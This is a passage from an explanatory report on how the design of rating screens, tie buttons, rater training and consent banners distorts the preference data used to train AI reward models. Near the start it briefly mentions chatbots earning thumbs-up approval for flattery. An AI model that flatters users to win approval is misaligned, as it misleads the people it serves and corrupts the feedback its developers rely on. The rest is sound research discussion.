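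The methods in this section all rely on such assumptions. Goldin and Reck assume that a consistent choice reveals a preference. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose the better answer more often than not, and that the chance of a mistake depends only on how close the answers are in quality. These assumptions are much more plausible than the idea that people want the opposite of what they choose, but a developer who adopts them should recognise that they were not inferred from the clicks.

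Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, records their purchases, and infers that they really like the products. A chatbot developer who treats every thumbs-up as a sign of benefit can similarly mistake users' approval of flattery for evidence that it helps them.

### Screens that the reward model never sees

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". Their examples include who the rater was and which instructions the rater followed. The screen the rater uses also fits this definition. They also state that the standard method assumes the order of the answers doesn't matter.

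When the context varies, a reward model trained in the standard way provably ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it would win against all the alternatives, assuming developers compare every pair equally often.

When a reward model is trained on comparisons from a mix of interfaces, its ranking of two answers can depend on that mix and on which other answers were in the data. Suppose that raters read the answers in 60% of comparisons and listen to them in the other 40%. Readers rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, while listeners rank them B, C, A. A then wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C. B wins only 40% against A but beats C every time. B's average win rate is therefore 70%, compared with 60% for A, so the reward model scores B higher. If the developer had left C out, the model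 would have scored A higher.

The Borda count also ignores how strong each preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students with college admissions. Most users have high incomes and find information about grants for poorer students slightly annoying, while the few poorer users benefit from it greatly. Because each comparison counts the same, the reward model learns to favor answers without the information. Differences between screens could have a similar effect. If most raters use a screen that rushes them and slightly prefer an answer without a safety warning, while the rest use a screen that gives them time and strongly prefer the answer with it, the reward model will favor the answer without the warning.

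Hidden context usually doesn't change the ranking of answers by average benefit if it adds independent noise of the same kind to every answer. Shuffling the answers makes the position effect similarly harmless, because it then helps every answer equally often. A screen distorts the ranking more if it favours one kind of answer, such as padded answers, because readers can skip padding that listeners have to sit through.

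No method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the average benefit, even with unlimited data. This limit is separate from the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It applies even if every rater always chooses what is best in that context, because a comparison records which option won but not by how much.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They then calculate:

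r² = variation between answers / (variation between answers + average variation within an answer's range)

An r² near 1 means that the answers themselves explain most of the scores. A low value suggests that something missing from the data affects the scores. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. When one version of the model was tested on this dataset, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

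A developer could run the same check on screens by training a separate model on the comparisons from each screen and another on the combined data. A much lower r² for the combined data would suggest that the screens produced different preferences. But if every rater used the same biased screen, r² could be high even though the scores were wrong, because there would be no differences between screens to detect.

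The developer could also include the screen each judgement came from as an input to the reward model, so that the context is no longer hidden. The model would learn separate scores for each screen, and the developer would have to choose which scores to use in training. The choice is easy for position, because setting b to zero treats both sides equally. But when the screens differ in whether people read or listen to the answers, or in how the question is worded, the data don't identify either version as neutral.

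### Testing the assumptions

Researchers can test some of the assumptions behind these inferences directly, and random assignment is the easiest to test. Farronato and colleagues checked whether each website had shown the six banners about equally often, and whether the people and sites in each group were similar. They found no significant differences.

A researcher can test the assumption that a frame pushes all choices in the same direction by showing the same judge both versions. This is simplest with AI judges, which don't remember their earlier choice. *BayesJudge* (2026) describes such a test on three models, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position term of −2.35, a strong preference for the second answer. It chose the second answer in both orders for 794 pairs and the first in both orders for only one, so the assumption almost holds. DeepSeek-V4-Flash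 had the smallest overall bias, with a term of only −0.11, but it broke the assumption most clearly. It chose the second answer in both orders for 68 pairs and the first in both orders for 38, and these opposite errors partly cancelled out in the overall term.

People may remember their first answer, so a repeat test needs a delay or a different but similar item. A researcher could also search the records of Farronato's participants, who each saw several designs, for people who consistently accepted less often when "accept" was on top.

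The frame must also be something people have no good reason to care about, but they might take a default or a top position as a recommendation. Goldin and Reck considered whether employees in the pension plan had read automatic enrolment as advice from their employer. If employees saw it as advice, those who were not enrolled automatically would probably have moved to the default contribution rate, but Goldin and Reck point to evidence that they didn't. For AI answers, a developer could tell half of the raters that the order is random. If the position effect shrinks for those raters, some of them had been treating the order as information.

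It is harder to establish whether consistent people are typical. Goldin and Reck suggest changing something that affects how carefully people choose but not what they want, such as time pressure. They extend their data-sharing example with invented numbers. In the original conditions, 75% of customers are consistent, and 53% of those want to share their data. When the company makes the choice easier, 45% of all customers give permission if they have to opt in and 50% if they have to opt out, so the consistent group grows to 95%. Only a quarter of the newly consistent customers want to share, so the original 53% was too high an estimate for all customers. A developer could use the same method by giving some raters more time or a simpler task.

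The assumption that consistent choices reflect preferences is the hardest to test, because a habit or a false belief can produce the same answer on every screen. One way to test it is to study choices where the researcher already knows the person's goal. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used driving tasks with fixed rewards, such as one point for collecting a coin and 50 for reaching the goal, and asked people to compare short stretches of driving. People with the same goal can still answer by different rules. One person might choose the stretch that earned more points, while another might choose the one with better driving decisions.

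Training people to follow one of these rules brought their answers close to it. Changing only the question had a weaker effect, which was significant for some rules and tasks but not others. A developer who assumes the wrong rule will misread the answers even if every rater is careful and consistent. These results are easier to interpret than most preference data because the rewards were fixed in advance. Real AI answers have no fixed rewards to check choices against, so a developer has to look for other evidence, such as whether raters still endorse a choice after learning that the answer was wrong.

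## Designing the question and the screen for a more faithful answer

Correcting answers afterward relies on assumptions that developers often can't test. A designer can sometimes prevent the distortion instead by changing the question or the screen. Most of these changes take little work, but few researchers have checked whether they produce a better model as well as better answers.

### Refusing as easily as accepting

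The remedy for obstruction is to make refusing as easy as accepting. The CNIL, the French data protection authority, requires this in its guidelines. It strongly recommends offering both options on the same screen, and its example banner has two identical buttons. Bielova and colleagues explain that such guidelines aren't binding, so a website can comply in other ways. Rulings against particular companies are binding, though, and recent French ones indicate that a banner must offer refusal on its first page.

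In September 2025, the CNIL announced fines of €325 million for Google and €150 million for the clothing retailer Shein in cases that involved cookies. Shein's site kept setting cookies after visitors clicked "refuse all", which no change to the button layout could fix.

In the audits described earlier, 12.6% of banners offered refusal on the first page in 2019 and 67% did in 2026, although the auditors looked at different kinds of websites. It is harder to say whether people now refuse more often. A good test would compare consent rates on the same websites before and after they added a first-page refusal button, but no such study seems to be public.

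Judging by the French experiment, adding the button might lead about 13 more people in 100 to refuse or customise. It would also save time, since refusing took up to 17 seconds on the banner that hid the option.

The European Union may soon write a similar rule into law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that people must be able to refuse "in an easy and intelligible manner with a single-click button or equivalent means", as quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. Commissioner Michael McGrath said that organisations would have to respect the choice for six months, RTÉ reported.

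The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Usercentrics' *eu digital omnibus package*, a page from a company that sells consent software, reports that the position keeps single-click refusal but lets a site ask again after four months. The position also drops a proposed duty to obey signals from browsers. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) adds that websites would need no consent for six listed purposes, such as measuring advertisements matched only to the page they appear on. None of this is law yet, and any of it could still change. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its position around February 2027.

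A single-click rule is slightly weaker than the French one, because a website could comply with it by making "accept" a large button and refusal a small text link. Experiments on colour suggest that most such designs would make little difference, but a link that people don't notice would have the same effect as a hidden option.

Bielova and colleagues doubt that equal buttons are enough. Their survey suggests that between 31% and 48% of people might want to refuse or customise, and the three designs that favoured refusal brought the rate within that range. But matching the total doesn't show that the people who refused were the ones who wanted to. If 40 people in 100 want to refuse, a banner that made 40 randomly chosen people refuse would match the total, even though about 24 of them wanted to accept.

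People's satisfaction with their own choice is better evidence. It was 64% for the banners with tracking labels or traffic-light colours, 54% for the plain banner and 44% for the one that hid the option to refuse. However, people who saw the tracking labels were less likely to think that the banner presented the options with their interests in mind.

### Buttons for ties, bad answers and no judgement

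On a rating screen, equal ease means that every honest answer takes the same effort to give, including answers that don't pick a winner. Without a tie button, a rater who can't tell which of two responses is better has to pick one, and that choice is recorded as if it were a preference.

Developers differ in how freely they let raters use these buttons. Raters for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could choose A, B, "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge", and didn't have to force a preference. The instructions for *Aya Model* (2024), a paper on a multilingual language model, offered "both good", "both bad" and "incomprehensible prompt", but told raters to use ties sparingly. A rater given that instruction may feel she is doing the job badly if she often declares a tie.

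Putting "both bad" and "cannot judge" on one button also loses information. If a chemist presses it because two answers about chemistry are wrong, the developer can use that judgement. If someone presses it because they know no chemistry, the developer should leave the response out.

Raters often declare ties. *TODO* (2024) found ties in 29.4% of the comparisons in a public Chatbot Arena dataset. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes each. The difference probably comes from which conversations were included and whether "both bad" counted as a tie. Ties were more common between closely matched models, as we would expect if people use the tie button honestly.

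Researchers disagree about whether to offer a "no preference" option. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) let listeners choose it when comparing two recordings, contrary to ISO 5495, an international standard for paired comparisons. The paper notes that the effects are debated but that the option tends to make results more precise. The option also distinguishes cases where nobody hears a difference from cases where half the listeners prefer each recording, which look the same under forced choice.

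Raters might also use a tie to avoid a difficult decision. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) studied judgements of aesthetic quality and found that raters' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, and the paper suggests that excessive ties hide real differences. The lower agreement may be partly mechanical, because a rater who declares many ties provides less information for ranking the items.

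A reward model needs a rule for what a tie means. Suppose that 50 raters in 100 prefer A, 20 prefer B and 30 see no difference. The Rao–Kupper formula extends the Bradley–Terry model with a number θ, which is larger when ties are more common:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + θ × exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + θ × exp(r_A − r_B))

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. These votes fit θ = 2 and a gap of 0.69 between the scores. If the screen has no tie button and the 30 undecided raters choose at random, A wins by 65 to 35 and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model estimates a gap of 0.62. The error is small in this example, but it grows as ties become more common. It is also larger if the undecided raters tend to pick the longer answer.

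*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with simulated labels. If raters find two answers equally good but must pick one, the reward model will misestimate how strong their preferences are. In the simulation they pick at random, which is the milder of these two cases.

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how tied pairs affect trained models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the models worse at translation and summarising, but adding them to versions of DPO with a term for ties did not.

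A developer can therefore keep ties without harming the model, but this doesn't show that a tie button improves it. To find out, researchers could show the same answers to two random groups of raters, one with the extra buttons and one without, and train a model on each group's choices. None of these studies seems to have done that.

### Positions, sliders and the order of questions

Randomising which answer appears first takes almost no effort and stops order effects from favouring one model. It also makes preferences look weaker, so the developer should record the order and estimate its effect.

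Designers have to randomise the order of the answers before the rater sees them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomised the order on screen and also entered each comparison twice in the training data, once with the sides swapped. The swapped copy stops the reward model from learning to favour one side, but if the layout changed a rater's choice, the wrong winner appears in both copies.

Raters who see numbers on a slider may anchor on them, so Broukhim and colleagues hid the numbers, as in the PRISM dataset. They didn't compare hidden numbers with visible ones, so the benefit is unmeasured. Hiding the numbers should also help with repeated items, because a rater can't remember that she gave an answer 70 last week. But the developer then can't give exact instructions, such as to give any answer with a factual error a score below 40.

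Raters use a scale differently from one another even when the numbers are hidden. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, each annotator's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65, and the share of their scores at either extreme (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators agreed more when they compared two items than when they scored them individually.

A screen can ask for both a choice and scores. *SAM Audio* (2025) reports that raters agreed more when they scored two outputs side by side and also stated a preference. However, each item took about two minutes, compared with one minute for the comparison alone, and an output still got lower scores when shown beside a better one.

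The order of the questions matters if raters adjust one answer to fit another. Raters in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) listened to two voice samples and chose A, B, "both good" or "both bad". The screen locked that choice before showing six detailed questions, so raters couldn't change it to fit their later answers. A lock is easy to build, but it also prevents raters from correcting mistakes they notice later.

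### Asking the same person again

Repeated questions can reveal answers with no stable opinion behind them. Ghafouri and colleagues list what a dataset needs for four checks:

| Check | What the developer needs | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Over time | The same item in separate sessions | Non-attitudes |
| Wording | Equivalent items in different words | Constructed preferences |
| Order | Random presentation | Raters who settle for the first acceptable option |
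| Meaning | Data about raters, and several items on the same quality | Raters who interpret the question differently |

These checks detect problems without fixing them, and they use up judgements that could have gone to new items. They also need many repeats. Someone who picks A 75% of the time will give the same answer twice in 62.5% of repeats (0.75² + 0.25²), compared with 50% for someone who picks at random between two options. Telling these two people apart with reasonable confidence takes about 64 repeated items per person.

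A developer can't judge an individual rater from a handful of repeated questions, but can combine repeats from many raters to compare types of question. If raters give the same answer when a question is repeated 90% of the time for factual questions and 55% of the time for tone, the tone comparisons need a clearer question or less weight. Whether such checks lead to a better reward model is still unknown.

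### How many raters each answer needs

Using several raters per answer reduces the noise from one person's mood, mistakes or unusual taste. Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when differences in scores come mostly from the answers and near 0 when they come mostly from the raters. It was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio with a single rater, and rose to 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio when the scores of about nine raters were averaged.

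The standard formula for the reliability of an average gives the figures for other group sizes, where r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Raters per answer | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

By a common rule of thumb, 0.75 counts as good, so nine raters are enough for audio and slightly too few for text. These estimates come from everyday conversations with chatbots, using pairs that often seem to have been close. Pairs with clearer differences would need fewer raters.

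At Lambert's lower estimate of a dollar per judgement, having nine raters judge each of 1,000 pairs would cost $9,000, compared with $1,000 for one rater. This may be worth it for a test set used to choose which model to release. For training, the same money might be better spent on single judgements of 9,000 different pairs, because the reward model can average over similar prompts. Broukhim and colleagues don't compare these options, but they find that AI ratings can predict how much raters will agree, so a developer could save the extra raters for pairs on which they are likely to disagree.

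Extra raters don't remove a bias that they all share.

### Teaching people how the algorithm will read their answers

Raters can also disagree because they understand "better" in different ways. In the delivery game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, a vehicle gains 50 points for reaching the goal and one for a coin, and loses one for each move. The researchers considered three rules that people might use to compare two short clips of driving:

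- Partial return is the number of points the vehicle collects during the clip.
- Regret measures how much worse the vehicle's decisions were than the best available ones.
- Change in expected return adds the points collected to the best score the vehicle can still expect, and subtracts what it could have expected at the start.

Suppose a vehicle starts five moves from the goal. Its best possible score is 50 − 5 = 45 points. In clip A it drives three moves the wrong way and picks up a coin on the last one, for a total of −2 points. It is now eight moves from the goal, so it can finish with at most −2 + 42 = 40. In clip B it drives three moves towards the goal, for −3 points, and can still finish with −3 + 48 = 45.

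Someone who judges by partial return prefers A, because its score is −2 and B's is −3. Someone who judges by regret prefers B, because A wasted five points and B wasted none. B is also better by change in expected return, which is 0 for B and −5 for A.

Regret and change in expected return differ only when luck is involved. For example, a tunnel might lead at random to a good or a bad place, with an average final score of 39, while the ordinary road gives a score of 35. A vehicle that takes the tunnel and comes out in the bad place, where the expected score is 30, has no regret because it made the right decision. But its expected return has fallen by 9, compared with 4 for a vehicle that took the road.

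If the algorithm is designed for partial return but the rater goes by regret, her click on B will lead to a wrong inference, however carefully she chose. The researchers tried three ways to bring people's answers closer to a chosen rule. The first showed the relevant number beside each clip, without telling people to use it. The second taught people to calculate the number, with examples, practice and feedback. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

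The table shows the share of answers that matched the chosen rule.

| Change | Rule | Control group | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the number | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
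| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| New question, game with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| New question, game with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Showing people the number worked for both rules, partial return and regret, but the researchers had to know the true rewards already, so it was a proof of concept. Training people also worked for both rules in the original game. When people moved to a space game with different rewards, training in partial return carried over but training in regret did not. The regret group found it harder to stay focused and felt less able to calculate the number, so the researchers suspect that the lesson tired them. The regret group also had less room to improve, because untrained people's answers already matched regret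 73% of the time.

Changing the question clearly had the intended effect only for partial return. In the game with tunnels, a question meant to encourage answers based on change in expected return ("Which path do you prefer to start with?") instead shifted people's answers towards regret, by the researchers' main statistical measure. A developer who rewrites a question should therefore test how the new wording affects people's answers.

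The training and question experiments had only nine or ten people per group, each judging about 50 pairs. The researchers excluded many people who didn't understand the game or weren't paying attention, including 19 of 49 in the first training experiment. They dropped 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. The trained groups also saw a different question at the end, such as which path had "the highest score so far" for people who had learned partial return, so some of the gain may have come from the question.

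Training has a price too. People took about twice as long with it, and the researchers paid them $7.50 instead of $3.75.

### When better answers don't produce a better model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also learned a reward function from each set of answers and tested how well a vehicle would drive if it followed that function. In most comparisons, answers given on the changed screens or by trained people led to near-optimal driving more often.

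Training in partial return was the main exception. In the original game it brought people's answers much closer to the rule, but the learned rewards performed poorly. In most pairs, both clips had three moves. Adding the same amount to the reward for every move raises both totals equally, so the answers can't show whether the algorithm has added too much. If it has, each extra move seems to increase the total reward, and the vehicle may wander forever instead of finishing. Pairs in which one clip ends early can prevent this, but the dataset had too few of the right kind. The results improved when the researchers added 50 such pairs with artificial labels.

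The opposite happened with regret in the space game. Training didn't bring answers closer to the rule, but the learned rewards still did better than the control group's. The researchers compared the rewards using performance curves without a significance test, so the difference could be luck.

None of these experiments trained a chatbot. The researchers note that the differences between the rules mostly disappear when people judge a single reply, and they expect their approach to matter more for longer tasks. For example, a rater who watches the first hour of a coding agent's work could reward either the features it has finished or the sound decisions that will make the remaining work easier.

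### Is training raters a kind of steering?

Teaching people which answer to give can look like another dark pattern. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they aren't trying to change what people want, only how people turn it into an answer, so that the algorithm interprets the answer correctly.

That reply is convincing for the delivery game because the researchers had told everybody what each move and coin was worth. It is harder to apply to AI answers because nobody has a list of what a rater values. Teaching raters to prefer cautious medical advice may clarify the question or change their view of how cautious an assistant should be, and their clicks would look the same either way.

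The researchers asked the trained participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. In the experiment with a new game, the averages were 6.6 and 4.8. People followed partial return more closely after training, although they only partly believed in it. Their answers became more predictable but may not pass the endorsement test for a genuine preference.

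A developer could instead choose the rule that people already follow. In the control groups for the games without tunnels, answers matched regret 56–73% of the time and matched partial return 49–60% of the time, with regret ahead in every group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues respond that no rule will describe everybody perfectly, and that developers may have good reasons to prefer a simpler one, such as that it is easier to compute.

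Rater training seems easiest to defend when it explains how the developer will interpret answers and lets raters apply their own values, as with the instruction "Judge the whole plan, including the steps still to come." An instruction such as "Prefer cautious plans" gives raters a policy to apply, so the developer should describe the resulting data as judgements under that policy.

### One comparison screen in full

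The screen specified below combines these remedies for one comparison of two written answers, such as the two about getting red wine out of a wool jumper.

| Part of the screen | Specification | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Which answer would help this person more? Check first that the advice is correct." | Puts accuracy before style |
| Answers | Side by side, with the same font and width, in random order | Keeps position from favouring one model |
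| Before answering | Buttons become active after the rater has scrolled through both answers | Makes it harder to stop at the first one |
| Buttons | "A is better", "B is better", "Equally good", "Both bad", "I can't judge" | Gives every honest answer a place |
| Button design | Same size and colour, one click each, nothing preselected | Equalises effort and avoids a default |
| After a choice of A or B | The choice locks, and a slider from "slightly better" to "much better" appears, with no numbers and no handle until the rater clicks on it | Records strength without a starting point |
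| Stored record | Both answers, their order, the button, the slider position if any, the exact question and the time taken | Lets the developer estimate the screen's effects later |

If a rater clicks the cold-water answer and places the slider near "much better", the developer records a win for that answer and can use the slider to estimate the strength of the preference. The developer counts both "Equally good" and "Both bad" as ties, using a formula that has a term for them. "Both bad" also means the developer should write new answers to the prompt. If the rater chooses "I can't judge", the developer leaves that choice out of training and sends the pair to somebody who knows about wool.

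Because three of the five buttons name no winner, raters might use them too often. The developer could test this by giving a random group a single "No clear winner" button in place of those three. Scrolling doesn't prove that a rater has read an answer, so the task should include a few pairs in which one answer is nonsense.

With 1,000 pairs, the developer could collect one judgement on each and have eight more raters judge 100 of them. The original raters could judge another 100 pairs again a week later with the sides swapped, and 100 more with the question reworded. That makes 2,000 judgements, twice as many as without these checks. A developer who has the budget for only 1,000 judgements would have to halve the number of pairs. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model trained on 500 pairs with these checks is better than one trained on 1,000 without them.

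## Asking less often, later or in general terms

Even a fair screen takes time to answer. Participants in the banner experiment visited 53 websites a week on average, so a fair banner on each would interrupt them 53 times. One alternative is to ask a single question that covers many cases, such as a browser setting for cookies or a general instruction to a chatbot. Another is to wait to ask until people know how things turned out.

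### Putting a dollar value on a banner

Farronato and colleagues put dollar values on different banners using a model that assigns a value to each action a visitor can take. The model also covers policies they had not tested.

| Response | Value to the visitor |
|---|---|
| Refuse all | 0, the reference point |
| Accept all | a |
| Open the settings to pick purposes | s − c |
| Close the banner | p × a + k |

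Here a is how much the visitor likes sharing data, s is the value of picking individual purposes, and c is the burden of the extra click. The probability p is the visitor's belief that closing the banner with the X means accepting. The last term, k, is the appeal of closing the banner in itself, which rose during the week. If a banner hides "accept" or "reject", the model subtracts c from that option too.

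The values then determine how likely each response is:

P(option) = exp(value of the option) / sum of exp(value) over all four options

With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

The researchers estimated that participants fell into three types. "Acceptors" (45%) like sharing data (*a* = 2.66). "Discerners" (37%) like it less (*a* = 1.21) and are more willing to pick purposes. "Rejectors" (18%) strongly dislike it (*a* = −4.96).

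On the first day, a discerner who thinks that closing a banner refuses cookies has a 66% chance of accepting and a 20% chance of refusing if the banner shows every option. Hiding "reject" lowers the value of refusing by c, which is 1.66 for her type, from 0 to −1.66. Her chance of refusing then falls to 4%, and her chance of accepting rises to 78%.

In the model, users' beliefs affect what they choose but not how the outcome is valued. A rejector who closes a banner to refuse cookies expects an outcome worth 0, but if the site treats closing as acceptance, the outcome is worth −4.96.

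To convert these units into dollars, the researchers assume that the burden of the extra click is the 4.07 seconds it takes. Someone who earns $42 an hour and visits 53 websites a week would lose about $2.50 worth of time a week if every site required the extra click. For a discerner, the click is a loss of 1.66 units, so each unit is worth about $1.50 a week.

### One choice for every website

The table gives the estimated value of each policy in dollars per person per week. Only the differences between policies are meaningful, because the model's zero point is arbitrary.

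| Policy | Everyone | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual US banner: "reject" hidden, closing accepts | 2.03 | 2.69 | −2.63 | 3.43 |
| European norm: all options shown, closing refuses | 2.58 | 2.66 | 0.91 | 3.28 |
| Best banner: all options shown, closing accepts | 2.65 | 2.92 | −0.12 | 3.63 |
| Best banner, and people know what closing does | 2.89 | 3.10 | 0.60 | 3.73 |
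| Browser refuses everything for everyone | 4.98 | 4.76 | 5.03 | 5.24 |
| Each person sets one choice in the browser | 6.63 | 6.94 | 5.03 | 7.01 |

A single choice in the browser is worth $3.74 more than the best banner shown to users with correct beliefs, while replacing the usual American banner with the best one gains about $0.60.

That gain comes from saving time. In the row for universal refusal, the $4.98 is entirely the value of time saved, because refusing itself is worth zero in the model. Letting people pick their own browser setting adds $1.65. Choosing site by site adds more, $2.89, because people can treat websites differently. Switching to a browser setting therefore saves people $4.98 in time but costs them $1.24 in flexibility.

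Participants' own opinions support this. At the end of the study, 62.4% said they would prefer a browser tool to site-by-site banners, and 13.4% preferred the banners.

### How much the result depends on the assumptions

The comparison depends most on how much people value their time. In a January 2026 revision, Farronato and colleagues calculate that the best banner would match the browser setting only if people valued their time at $3.10 an hour. The figures in the table imply a somewhat higher but still low break-even point, about a fifth of the value the researchers assumed.

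The model also treats the whole effect of hiding a button as the result of the extra time needed to reach it. Suppose half of the effect came from people who didn't realise where "Cookie Settings" led. Four seconds would then be worth half as many units, so each unit would be worth twice as many dollars, and the lost flexibility would cost $2.48. The browser setting would still be better by about $2.50.

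These estimates assume that every website shows a banner. Most Americans see far fewer, so they would save less time than the model suggests.

The finding that closing a banner should count as acceptance is much less secure. Compared with the European norm, this default leaves acceptors $0.26 and discerners $0.35 better off, but rejectors $1.03 worse off. It is better on average only because rejectors are just 18% of the sample. If they were about 23%, with the other types in the same proportion, the two defaults would be equally good on average. A modest change in who took part could therefore reverse the advice. European regulators also disagree about the default. The French and Luxembourg authorities treat closing as refusal, while the Italian and Swedish ones treat it as indecision.

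The browser setting doesn't depend on the mix in this way, because all three types gain at least $3 from it.

In autumn 2025, the researchers surveyed 320 of their original participants, 471 other Americans and 471 Europeans, and found similar attitudes to privacy in all three groups. This is some reassurance about the original sample, but all three groups came from the same recruitment platform, and the survey didn't measure how the new groups behave on real banners. Overall, 73.3% of respondents rated a browser-wide control above their preferred banner. The amounts people named for each design depended heavily on whether the researchers asked what they would pay for it or what they would accept to go without it.

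Farronato and colleagues leave out effects on other people. When many people share their data, companies can make better guesses about those who don't, so one person's acceptance can reduce another's privacy. Counting this effect would make acceptance less attractive as a default. Their model also includes only benefits to visitors, not any advertising income that websites would gain or lose.

The economist Ginger Zhe Jin (2026), who discussed the paper at the US Federal Trade Commission, asks whether so many people accept because they fear that refusing will make a site less convenient. She also asks whether websites would get around a browser setting with fingerprinting or new pop-ups, as she says happened after Apple introduced its tracking prompt. New pop-ups would be especially damaging because most of the estimated gain comes from not having to answer pop-ups.

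The design of a browser setting can steer people too, but in the model it steers nobody and everyone answers it. If the setting were hard to find and the browser accepted cookies by default, rejectors would get $0.37 a week instead of $5.03. Asking only once saves time but makes the design of the question much more important.

### Privacy signals in California and the EU

A browser can pass on such a choice by automatically sending websites a privacy signal, a message that states the user's decision about tracking. EDRi's *Privacy signals* (2026), a guide from a European campaign group, explains that users decide once and can change their minds at any time. An earlier signal, Do Not Track, relied on websites to comply voluntarily and failed.

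Its successor, Global Privacy Control, has legal force in some places. Farronato and colleagues report that privacy laws in 12 US states require companies to respect it. In California, businesses covered by the state's privacy law must treat it as a request not to sell or share the user's data. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo can already send the signal, while Chrome users need an extension. California's Opt Me Out Act, signed in October 2025, will require browsers to include a setting that sends such a signal from 1 January 2027.

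The California signal is narrower than the setting in the welfare model. It lets people object to the sale and sharing of their data but not give consent, and websites may still show a banner. People who are happy to accept cookies would therefore save little time, although they make up most of the sample and account for most of the estimated gain.

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal was closer to the model. According to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying*, its Article 88b would have required websites to respect choices that people had set once in a browser or digital wallet. The requirement would have applied after technical standards became available, and people could still have consented to individual websites.

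The member states deleted that article from their negotiating position in October 2026. Rijo reports that the wider package has drawn more than 1,000 amendments in the European Parliament, and negotiations can't start until Parliament agrees on its own position. As of late 2026, websites have no EU-wide duty to obey a browser's consent signal, and they may never have one.

Some of the opposition was about who would control the consent question. Polish diplomats warned that browser signals could give the largest technology companies a competitive advantage, according to The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback*. The worry is reasonable because some of those companies both make browsers and sell advertising. The Commission had also offered publishers an exemption that would have let them ignore a refusal sent by the browser and ask again, so people who refused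 might have saved no time on news sites.

KIberblick explains that the member states' text would also let developers use personal data to build and run AI systems on the legal ground of "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent. Developers often rely on this ground already, but its use has been legally disputed. Not asking saves people even more time than asking once, but then nobody finds out what they want.

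### What people write when they instruct an AI

AI developers can replace thousands of judgements about particular answers with a few general principles for an AI judge to apply.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines the principles people offered in PRISM, the dataset in which people rated chatbot answers. Before talking to the chatbots, 1,500 people from 75 countries imagined they were instructing an AI and described in two to five sentences how it should always behave. They could also mention behaviour they didn't want and how the AI should adapt to different situations.

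Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Fewer than a quarter of people asked for any other value. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources for each claim, some expert opinion, and some the inclusion of unpopular views. They disagreed openly about whether an AI should seem human and how strict its safety limits should be.

Written answers can include conditions that a click can't, and people often distinguished between what an AI should do by default and on request. For example, someone might want short answers normally but a full explanation when she asks for one, a rule she couldn't express by picking the shorter of two answers.

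A person who didn't mention safety may have taken it for granted, so the low percentages don't mean that most people reject the values they didn't mention. The average answer was only 40 words long, and people typically spent 13 minutes on the whole survey of about 20 questions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale therefore describe the answers as "top of mind" preferences.

Principles also leave a lot open to interpretation. Two people who labelled the values in the same sample of answers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An AI judge has to make similar guesses, and its developer may not notice which interpretation it has applied.

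Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that AI models still make false statements, despite the demand for accuracy, because current training methods fail to identify what people want. That doesn't follow, since a developer may know that people want accurate answers and still be unable to train a model that always gives them.

### Stated priorities and the answers people reward

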